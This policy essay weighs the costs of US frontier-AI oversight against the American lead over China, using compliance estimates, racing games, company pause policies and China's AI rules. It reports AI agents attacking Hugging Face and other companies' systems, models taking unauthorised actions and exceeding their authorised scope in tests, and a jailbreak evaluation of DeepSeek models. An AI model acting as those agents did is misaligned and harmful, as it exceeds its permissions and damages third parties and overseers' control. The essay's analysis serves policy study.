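A rule proposed under President Biden's executive order, whose repeal Sacks welcomed, would have required developers of the largest models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. Rinehart (2025) recounts in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that the department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Industry groups said that was far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Even $815,500 is less than 0.2% of $500 million.

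The best-known European estimates are higher, but they mostly concern other kinds of AI. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats a claim that the EU's AI Act could add up to 17% to development costs. CEPS (2021), a think tank whose researchers had worked on the underlying study, said that the 17% applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. It also said that the Center for Data Innovation's estimate of €31 billion over five years grossly exaggerated the cost. These figures were for an early draft's rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in education or critical infrastructure. They are a poor guide to the cost of the later EU code for frontier models, whose safety chapter applies to only 5 to 15 companies worldwide, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

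A more relevant estimate comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which calculated the cost of complying with a strict draft of the rules for general-purpose models. The estimate covers five extra staff working on internal tests for three months or more, as well as outside tests, technical documents and a quality control system.

| Operations used in training | Investment per model | Cost of compliance | Share |
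|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The investment grows about 33-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the cost of compliance less than doubles. This supports Vance's complaint that rules burden small companies more, and is a good reason for California and New York to exempt smaller developers from most duties. For large developers the cost is tiny, even if the estimate is several times too low.

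The Future Society put the cost of compliance for OpenAI's GPT-4 at about €1 million, or 0.22% of an investment of €457 million. That percentage may well be too low. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and it counted the full price of a developer's chips as investment in one model, although the developer can use them to train others. The same sum is more than 1% of the $78 million that Wilson gives for training GPT-4.

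Audits are the hardest part of oversight to price. Illinois will require them every year, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, but there is no established market for them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the audits and tests in OpenAI's proposed federal framework depend on methods that "do not yet exist".

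### Delays to a release and delays to development

Voluntary tests currently take little time. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to an unreleased model at one developer was between two and three weeks. By July 2026 some evaluators were getting only days, Axios reports. Tests this short can hardly delay a release much, but evaluators complain that they don't have time to test thoroughly. The reviews of 30 to 60 days in the American AI Security Act would give them more time but delay releases more.

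Delays accumulate from one model to the next if they hold up development, but not if they hold up only release. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every six months and a law requires a one-month review before release. Every model reaches customers one month late, but the developer's research stays on schedule because it uses the model internally and starts on the next one during the review. If the law also forbids using a model to build its successor until the review is over, the first model reaches customers one month late, the second two months late and the third three months late.

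While a release is delayed, the developer earns nothing from the model and learns nothing from how customers use it, which could slow later research a little. Customers may also choose a Chinese model that is already available.

Some evaluators want to test models earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a dangerous model can do harm during training or internal tests, before its release. The attack on Hugging Face supports his argument. Earlier tests needn't take more time if evaluators can examine a partly trained model while training continues. But if training has to stop until they finish, the tests delay that model and possibly every later one.

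### How a small slowdown adds up

A one-off delay takes a fixed amount off the US lead, while a lasting slowdown takes a little more every month. If Chinese developers keep to their present pace, and American developers would otherwise advance equally fast, then:

lead left = starting lead − one-off delay − (slowdown × months elapsed)

With a starting lead of six months, the results after two years are:

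| Effect on American development | Months lost | Lead left |
|---|---|---|
| One-off delay of a month | 1 | 5 months |
| 5% slower | 1.2 | 4.8 months |
| 25% slower | 6 | None |

After 20 months, the 5% slowdown has delayed developers as much as the one-off month, and the delay keeps growing. It would also be easier to overlook, because nobody would see a finished model waiting for approval. A lawmaker who wants to protect the lead should therefore worry less about a single review than about a rule that makes researchers slightly less productive every day. The US would lose less of its lead if Chinese developers depended on copying American models, since they would slow down too.

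OpenAI's new monitoring is an example of a possible lasting cost. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company expanded the automated systems that check its models for unauthorised actions. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models. SB 53 doesn't require this monitoring.

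As an extreme case, suppose monitoring added 20% to all of a developer's computing and the developer could not get more chips. It would have a sixth less compute for everything else. If its progress also slowed by a sixth, it would lose four months over two years. But progress may not fall in proportion to compute. If a 16-fold advantage in compute gives a 13-month lead, as the estimates in the previous section imply, losing a sixth of American compute would shorten the lead by slightly less than one month. That loss would not increase over time if the developer's compute kept growing at its usual rate. The actual delay should be shorter on either assumption, because OpenAI monitors only part of its computing.

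### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI was one of two developers that stopped some of their own work in the summer of 2026. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs then continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. It began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

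After its models took unauthorised actions during tests, Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the time the company described the changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, but some parts were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* reports that from early April Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, which took priority over research where necessary.

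Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at about the time it disclosed these pauses. The commentary *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* suggests that Fable 5.1 had finished training well before its release, so a halt to training would affect later models. OpenAI's pauses would probably also affect later models, since the large runs it held back longest were for future versions of Astra. Neither company's release therefore shows that pausing caused little delay or expense.

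If OpenAI had stopped all its research for two weeks, it would have used up about 8% of a six-month lead. The company stopped only some of its research, but holding its largest run for longer and moving projects to safer systems added an unknown delay. Nobody outside the company knows what its schedule would have been without the pause.

These pauses are also a weak guide to what a law would cost. The companies chose which work to stop, kept other work going, and resumed when they were satisfied. Officials might stop the wrong work or take weeks to confirm that a repair was good enough. But a company that pauses alone loses ground to its American competitors. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A law that bound every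 American developer would remove the disadvantage of pausing alone, though not the risk of losing ground to China.

Both companies paused because of their models' unauthorised actions, not because a rule required it, so weak safeguards can cause delays too. A precaution that delayed training by two days would save time on average if it had more than a one-in-seven chance of preventing a two-week halt.

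### Lessons from privacy, pollution and aviation rules

Like Vance, Brookings' *The global AI race*, a late 2024 commentary that favours light regulation, cites the GDPR. It mentions research finding that complying with this privacy law reduced profits by 8%, but that figure doesn't measure any effect on the speed of research. The GDPR also restricts how almost any business can use personal data, which many businesses depend on, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't limit the data, chips or methods that a developer may use. The finding is therefore a fair warning about broad rules for everyone who builds or uses AI, but it is weak evidence about requiring safety reports from a handful of very large companies.

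The commentary also links regulation to European start-ups raising less than half as much venture capital as American ones in 2023. But the AI Act was not yet law in 2023, and Europe and the United States differ in many other ways that affect investment.

Supporters of regulation have their own theory, the Porter hypothesis. In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that a well-designed environmental rule can lead companies to innovations that recover some, all or more than all of the cost of complying. For example, a factory that has to reduce a pollutant might discover it has been throwing away a valuable chemical. Abiri cites their article and a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage innovation in cleaner technology.

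This is reasonable evidence that rules don't have to ruin an industry. But the innovation in the review was in cleaner technology, which the rules were meant to encourage. Rules for AI might similarly encourage better monitoring, better security, and ways to keep a model within its instructions. Some of this would make models more useful, since a customer can give more work to an agent that respects its permissions. But these improvements wouldn't necessarily help a developer train a more capable model sooner.

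An effect that is small for a factory may be large in AI. A chemical company might hardly notice a two-month delay, but the same delay would be a third of a six-month lead in AI. The country that writes a rule also may not get all the benefit. Abiri credits environmental standards with creating two electric car makers, Tesla and China's BYD.

Wilson and Amodei both compare AI testing with aviation. Aircraft manufacturers have built a large industry under strict safety rules, and passengers would probably fly less without them. But we can't tell from this how much faster manufacturers would have developed new aircraft under weaker rules. A manufacturer can also sell the same type of airliner for decades, so a year of tests takes up a small part of its commercial life. A frontier model may be out of date within months, and evaluators know much less about how to test it. Aviation shows that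 an industry can thrive under prior approval, but it doesn't show that AI developers could go through prior approval without losing much of a six-month lead.

### Whether oversight raises trust and adoption

Wilson argues that safety tests would increase adoption, but the argument is based on survey figures about trust, not adoption. The surveys found that 96% of Americans thought "principles and practices of trustworthy AI" were important for trust, while 30% thought existing regulation was enough to make AI safe.

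Only 5% of American businesses used AI when Wilson wrote. Many more have adopted it since, without a law requiring tests, so a lack of trust cannot have prevented adoption entirely. It could still slow adoption in hospitals or banks, where a mistake may be very expensive.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument. When people can't tell whether an AI system is trustworthy, they may avoid a useful one or adopt a dangerous one. It therefore proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would work even if someone tried to deceive the auditor. If customers could rely on these levels, they would probably use some systems more and others less. That would be a benefit even if total adoption stayed the same, whereas Wilson predicts a steady rise in adoption.

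The effect also depends on what auditors examine. A hospital choosing an AI model wants to know whether it summarises medical records correctly and keeps them confidential, and an audit of the model's ability to help with biological weapons wouldn't cover either. An audit of how well an AI agent stays within its permissions would be more useful, especially after agents from OpenAI broke into other companies' systems. Rules on security and control are therefore more likely to increase adoption than rules on weapons.

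Safeguards can also make a product less attractive. OpenAI warned that its extra checks on Astra might sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity work, and could interrupt agents on long tasks unrelated to security. A business whose agents kept stopping might switch to a Chinese model with fewer checks. Researchers could measure the overall effect by comparing sales of similar models with and without independent audits. The new Illinois law may not allow that comparison, because it requires audits of all the leading developers.

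## Whether a larger lead makes developers more careful

A company that is well ahead can spend more time on safety and still finish first. Anthropic's case for a longer American lead depends partly on companies choosing to spend the extra time that way. Researchers have studied this choice with simplified mathematical games, and the companies' policies and decisions give some evidence of what they do in practice.

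### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early game of this kind, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

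A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team builds a working AI, the first team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much it dislikes losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival can win only with a safety level below s − Δ. The rival therefore compares two payoffs:

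- If it overtakes the leader, its AI works with a probability just under s − Δ, so that is its expected payoff.
- If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the rival can expect s(1 − e).

The rival lets the leader win as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. Because s is also the leader's chance of success, the leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps it in front, which is s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. If it were any more careful, the rival would cut its own precautions and overtake it.

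If full precautions would delay a developer by a year, a three-month lead is Δ = 0.25 and a six-month lead is Δ = 0.5. The table shows the chance of disaster.

| Lead | Rival thinks losing is as bad as a disaster (e = 1) | Rival thinks losing is half as bad (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 75% | 50% |
| 6 months | 50% | None |

With a three-month lead over the more hostile rival, the leader can take only a quarter of the full precautions. If the lead doubles or the hostility halves, it can take half of them, and if both happen, it can take them all.

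These percentages illustrate how a longer lead affects risk and are not forecasts. A policy that doubled the lead and doubled the rival's aversion to losing would leave the risk at 50%. This is a problem for export controls if, as Ding argues, they damage cooperation with China. Faster safety work would help as much as a longer lead. If full precautions took only six months, a three-month lead would carry the same risk as a six-month lead does in the table.

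More competitors generally make the race more dangerous, because the second-best team tends to be closer to the best. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and e = 1, the paper's formula gives an average risk of 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

### Why a leader might keep racing

The teams in this game choose their safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that watch each other and can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. In this model, safety knowledge grows at a steady pace, and the danger begins when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge.

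Being ahead is profitable in this game, so a leader that pauses loses profit as its rival catches up. If the risk is high enough and safety knowledge isn't too far behind, the leader may wait for its rival, after which both advance no faster than safety knowledge does. If safety knowledge is far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing to protect its lead despite the danger.

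A lead gives a company time to slow down, but slowing down uses up the lead. Even a small disadvantage from doing so can be enough to make the company race. In one example, if the leader slows down until its rival draws level and the rival never slows down in return, the leader ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout, so it races.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a racing game in pairs. In each round, players chose between a safe option, which moved them one step, and an unsafe option, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more but raised their risk of a setback. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead, which is consistent with the argument that a lead makes developers more careful.

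The evidence is weak, however. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the data failed to support the hypotheses they had registered in advance, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. The effect also applied to cases where both players had just played safe, and the estimates suggest that players who had just taken the unsafe option became no more careful as their lead grew. A company that gained its lead by taking safety risks might similarly keep taking them.

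The most reliable predictor of unsafe play was whether the opponent had just played unsafe. This suggests that a company's caution may depend as much on what its rivals do as on how far behind they are.

### When rules help and when they harm

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, use another game to work out when a race needs rules. A team that ignores safety works v times as fast as a careful one, but it has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its winnings. When the race is short and the prize for winning is very large, two thresholds matter:

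- If p is above 1 − 1/v, the teams do better when all of them are careful.
- If p is above 1 − 1/(3v), teams tend to become careful without any rules.

The first threshold exists because two careless teams finish v times as fast as two careful ones but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p. Carelessness therefore benefits them as a group only if v(1 − p) is more than 1. The second threshold is higher because a careless team can take the whole prize from a careful rival instead of sharing it, so teams are still tempted to cut corners at levels of risk where everyone would be better off if nobody did.

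If ignoring safety makes a team 50% faster, the thresholds for the risk of a setback are 33% and 78%. Between them, rules help. Above 78%, teams are careful anyway because they fear a setback, so rules add little. Below 33%, rules do harm because they delay benefits that are worth more than the risk. Adding teams raises the upper threshold, so rules help in a wider range of cases. In a long race with a distant prize, teams may even be too careful, and in the game it is then better to encourage some risk.

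Han and colleagues count only the benefits and setbacks of the teams in the race, which limits how far the lower threshold supports putting speed first. Few people would accept a 30% chance of disaster just because the developers expected to come out ahead. If the harm falls mainly on outsiders, rules are worthwhile at much lower levels of risk.

### What the two games leave out

The game by Han and colleagues doesn't give either team a head start, so it can show when rules help but not whether a lead makes teams more careful. The game by Armstrong and colleagues includes a lead, but the teams can't respond to each other over time or make an agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this game also assumes a disaster affects every firm equally. In practice, a company whose model causes an accident may face lawsuits that its competitors don't, which gives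 it an extra reason to be careful.

Both games also assume that precautions only slow a team down, but the training pauses of 2026 show that poor precautions can cause delays too. A company that understood this would be more careful than either game predicts, even with no lead.

Most importantly for the American debate, both games treat each competitor as a single decision-maker, but the United States has several companies that compete with one another as well as with China. The country's lead is therefore different from any one company's lead.

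### What company policies say about competitors

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its models reached a new level of capability before it had the required safeguards, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped this promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

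Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to following the stricter recommendations only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

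Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer). In April 2026 the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit (Anthropic, 2026).

The most direct support for the idea that a lead makes developers careful is that Anthropic, a leading company, has written it into its policy. But the policy is voluntary, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to conclude that its lead is too small. If every developer reasoned the same way, only the leader would ever pause, and only when it felt safe from the others.

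Anthropic isn't the only company that would want its rivals to pause too. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. He answered, "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that as well. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which quotes both men, shows that when the risk is high compared with the profits from going further, each firm wants to stop if its rival stops, but not otherwise. It needs confidence that its rival will stop, and it can have that without a large lead.

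In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its policy's requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

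The clause has some logic, since withholding a dangerous ability does less good once anyone can get it elsewhere. The clause doesn't depend on how far ahead OpenAI is, but a competitor further behind would take longer to build a comparable system, so a longer lead would delay when OpenAI could use the clause.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The simplest version of the argument wouldn't predict this decision.

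OpenAI had no comfortable lead at the time. Earlier in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had given OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53 points on its combined index, in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, six days before the news, and it scored 58 on the same index. If close competition always made developers less careful, OpenAI would probably have released its new model.

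OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and California's attorney general opened an investigation in September. Businesses are also unlikely to want an agent that goes beyond its instructions. These reasons would apply whether OpenAI was ahead or behind. The decision also cost OpenAI less revenue than it may seem, because the company could keep selling GPT-6 Astra.

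The case shows that a developer can hold back a model without being far ahead, and that accidents, investigations and customers' expectations may be strong enough reasons to do so. Lawmakers can strengthen some of these reasons without waiting for a longer lead, for instance by making companies liable for harm. One decision can't show that competition has no effect, though. With less pressure, OpenAI might have noticed the fault earlier or trained the model differently.

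### The nearest rival is usually American

Epoch AI found that first place in AI capability changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Chinese models trailed by months for most of this period, so the companies that overtook the leader were presumably almost all American.

The time until another company takes first place roughly indicates how long the leader could pause development, though it is not quite the same as a lead. If full precautions take a year, a seven-week advantage is Δ = 0.13. In the game by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader whose rival has e = 1 could take only 13% of full precautions without losing its lead. It could take 50% if its nearest rival were a Chinese company six months behind.

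If tighter export controls doubled the American lead over China to a year, the leading company's closest American competitor would still be seven weeks behind, so the leader would have no more time for safety than before. This suggests that a longer national lead gives no single company more time for safety unless common rules bind all the American developers. I inferred this from the game and Epoch's figures. Neither source draws that conclusion, and there are several ways to test it.

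The original game assumes that all rivals have the same aversion to losing, e. If they differ, the leader has to keep its safety level below Δ/e for every rival, where Δ is its lead over that rival in years, so the lowest of these limits caps how careful it can be. A Chinese rival six months behind with e = 1 imposes a limit of 0.5. An American rival seven weeks behind imposes a lower limit unless its e is below about 0.27.

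An American company may well prefer losing to another American company over losing to a Chinese one. But it would still lose customers, investors and staff, so it is doubtful that it would mind losing to an American rival only about a quarter as much. If it did, the lead over China would limit how careful it could be more than its lead over American rivals would, and extending the lead over China would help.

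If a larger national lead makes companies more careful, they should weaken their promises when the lead shrinks. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the gap had grown slightly by Epoch's general measure but was narrowing in hacking ability by UK AISI's. The timing therefore doesn't settle whether the lead affects how careful companies are. Anthropic's stated reason is somewhat more informative, because it refers to other developers in general and would apply equally if they were all American.

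OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra and the training pauses of 2026 show that individual companies have some room to slow down even when no law binds their competitors. Extending the national lead probably adds little to this room while other American companies remain close.

If, as Anthropic argues, governments regulate more readily when the race isn't close, a longer lead could still make developers more careful by making it easier to pass a rule that applies to all of them.

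### What a common rule would have to cover

If the same rule applied to every American developer, only the gap with China would limit how careful each company could be. In the example above, each could take 50% of full precautions instead of 13%.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed game. In the game, three developers race from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of compute they use for research would lengthen the race to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 4%. If only one developer adopted the limit, its rivals would slow down only partly, and most of the benefit would depend on the limit applying to them too.

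Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the results illustrate an argument rather than estimate the real risk. The game also leaves out foreign competitors, and a 51-month slowdown would last many times longer than the American lead over China. Gan's results therefore support a common rule over restraint by one company, but they don't show that the United States could safely adopt such a strict rule alone.

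The choice of rule also matters. In the same game, a rule that requires every developer to use a quarter of its compute for safety, but doesn't limit speed, reduces the risk only from 75% to about 54%. The White House accord doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects the race to stay as fast as before, although the accord's audits could still make development safer. The same reasoning applies to disclosure laws, which don't remove the reward for arriving first.

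Gan also considers having every developer publish its discoveries about AI capabilities immediately, so that nobody could get ahead. All of them would then slow to the pace they would choose together. That might work among American companies, but the discoveries would also reach Chinese developers, so few supporters of a national lead would accept it.

Companies might also restrain each other without a law. Fudenberg and Koh find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that firms always race when the risk is low enough. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can last, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their most advanced models, since a firm can then build a lead before its rival notices.

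This seems to conflict with a finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, e = 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the average risk in their game is 50% when nobody knows any team's capability, even its own, and 67% when everybody knows every team's capability. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong's game choose only once. A team that learns its rival is close may take more risks, but it can't reward the rival's restraint or respond if the rival speeds up. Real companies can do both, so the newer game is probably the better guide here.

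One reason to extend oversight to models that companies use only internally is to reassure each company that its competitors are keeping to an agreed pace. The risk summaries that California requires for these models can't do this because they are confidential. An outside evaluator could confirm to all the companies that each was keeping to the pace, without revealing how any of them trained its models.

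## How China regulates AI and what it would agree to

Chinese developers already work under what Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations. This weakens an assumption often made by opponents of American AI rules, that the rules would bind only one side. An American law on catastrophic risk could still be one-sided, however, if the Chinese rules deal with other problems.

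### Before a Chinese chatbot reaches the public

A Chinese company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public has four main duties:

1. **Algorithm filing.** A company whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This applies to generative AI and to older systems such as those that recommend videos.
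2. **Security assessment.** The company submits a security assessment with the filing. A standard from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, lists tests to run before release. It also calls for monitoring afterwards, and for keeping the machines that train a model separate from those that serve customers.
3. **Content labelling.** The company must label what its AI generates. Chinese rules and draft laws also call for hidden identifiers, which help others trace where a file came from.
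4. **Limits on human-like services.** Rules for chatbots that act as companions took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly before, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that two of the largest providers would withdraw some products.

In California, by contrast, a developer only has to publish a report by the day it releases a model, and no official has to read it first. Werbach describes the Chinese chatbot assessments as a form of licensing. If that is right, Chinese officials already have a power over releases that Congress is still debating.

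The Chinese duties apply to companies that provide services, so they do little to govern a model that a developer uses only for its own research. California's law goes further by requiring large developers to send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state.

### Political control and catastrophic risk

According to Sheehan, China's early rules were meant to stop AI from disrupting the government's control of information online. Regulators later used the same filing and testing system for labelling and companion chatbots, and are starting to use it for AI agents. Labelling protects people from deception, and the companion rules protect users, but neither would stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon.

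Chinese tests cover some dangerous subjects, but often treat them as forbidden content. A safety benchmark from CAICT, a state-linked research institute, placed hazardous chemicals in the same category as gambling and pornography. Such a test measures whether a model will produce a forbidden answer, whereas an American test for dangerous abilities is supposed to measure how much more the model helps someone build a weapon than an internet search would.

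The two tests can give opposite results. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses to do so would pass the content test and fail the ability test. If its developer published the weights, anyone could remove the refusals, and the content test would not have revealed that risk. The difference matters more in China because many Chinese developers release their weights.

Chinese regulators have hesitated over whether to address weapons created with AI. A 2024 version of the TC260 standard mentioned using AI to create chemical or biological weapons, but the committee removed this from a later draft. The standard also refers to AI that writes malicious software. Chinese documents from that period contain some discussion of models that copy themselves or evade human control, but much less than American ones.

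The claim that American rules would bind only one side is therefore false for AI rules in general, but it is closer to true for rules on weapons and loss of control, the main subject of the American proposals.

### Whether the rules slowed Chinese developers

Sheehan writes that China built this system over four years without dramatically slowing innovation. Chinese developers stayed within months of the best American models while registering their algorithms and testing their models, which is good evidence that mandatory registration and testing don't have to ruin an industry.

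China's experience is weaker evidence that such rules cause little delay. Analysts measure China's lag by release dates, so the lag already includes any time a Chinese model spends waiting for officials. If Chinese models are six and a half months behind, the rules could account for several of those months, and nobody outside the companies would know.

Delay also hurts a follower less than a leader. A Chinese developer whose model is waiting for approval can still learn from American models already on sale, while an American developer at the frontier has nobody ahead of it to learn from. And testing for forbidden political content may be much quicker than thoroughly testing a model's ability to hack a network. China's experience therefore supports the case for registration and routine tests, but it offers little evidence of how much an American veto over dangerous models would set back American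 developers.

### How Chinese models respond to malicious requests

In September 2025, CAISI evaluated several DeepSeek models using openly malicious requests combined with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get round a model's refusals. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, while the American models used for comparison complied with 8%. R1 also refused Anthropic's biological weapons questions less often than Claude did.

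DeepSeek developed R1-0528 while China's testing rules were in force, so the rules evidently did not ensure that the model would keep refusing when a determined user tried to jailbreak it. But the model dates from May 2025 and comes from one company, so the result is a poor guide to Chinese models in late 2026. The result also matters less for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because a user who can retrain the model to stop refusing does not need to jailbreak it.

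Chinese developers have also published less about dangerous abilities than American ones. The technical reports on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini, from 2023 and 2024, all described tests for dangerous abilities. The Chinese company Baichuan reported testing its models' general abilities and how well they followed human values, but reported no tests for dangerous abilities. A white paper from Tencent shows that Chinese companies knew about the American tests.

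Some Chinese AI companies have made voluntary promises. Zhipu, for example, signed the safety commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, although China's government did not sign the statement governments issued there. American companies have weakened their voluntary promises when competition grew, and there is no obvious reason to expect Chinese companies to keep theirs more firmly.

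### Where American and Chinese documents agree

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two researchers then independently judged how much the countries agreed on each topic and settled their differences by discussion.

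| Agreement | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and others |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can interpret; dangerous abilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; tests, including simulated attacks |
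| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and compute; liability; trial schemes |

Agreement was only weak on disclosure, the measure that most sides of the American debate could accept. Disclosure here means telling the public or officials what a developer found in its tests, whereas the strong agreement about users was on telling customers how a product works.

An agreement that "developers will assess their models" would satisfy both countries but leave open whether the assessor must be independent. American companies had promised outside security tests partly because an independent tester may find what the developer missed. Alibaba's white paper, by contrast, treats a third party as an option for companies that can't do the evaluation themselves. A draft Chinese law by legal scholars would similarly let developers of critical AI either assess it themselves every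 year or hire someone else to do it.

The most useful area of agreement between the US and China may be preventing the theft of model weights. Documents from both countries call for developers to prevent it, and Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that the two governments discuss how to keep advanced models away from criminals and other groups that neither government controls. Neither government gains if such a group steals a model, even though each might still want to steal from the other.

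The comparison is dated because the researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and much of the American material came from President Biden's executive order, which Trump later rescinded. They also left out state laws, which now contain America's main disclosure duties. Ding and Loke, who both doubt that China is racing to AGI, wrote the paper with six others, so it isn't independent support for their view. The paper is most useful as a list of subjects that officials could discuss without first persuading each other that a problem exists.

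### The talks since September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. The first meeting took place in September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the meeting. Including AI in talks that also cover tariffs gives senior officials a reason to attend, but it also makes it easier to trade safety for something else.

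After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a second meeting for November and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

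On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been technical conversations but nothing to announce. IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) quotes him calling the conversations "a work in progress".

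After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. The Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), says only that the countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

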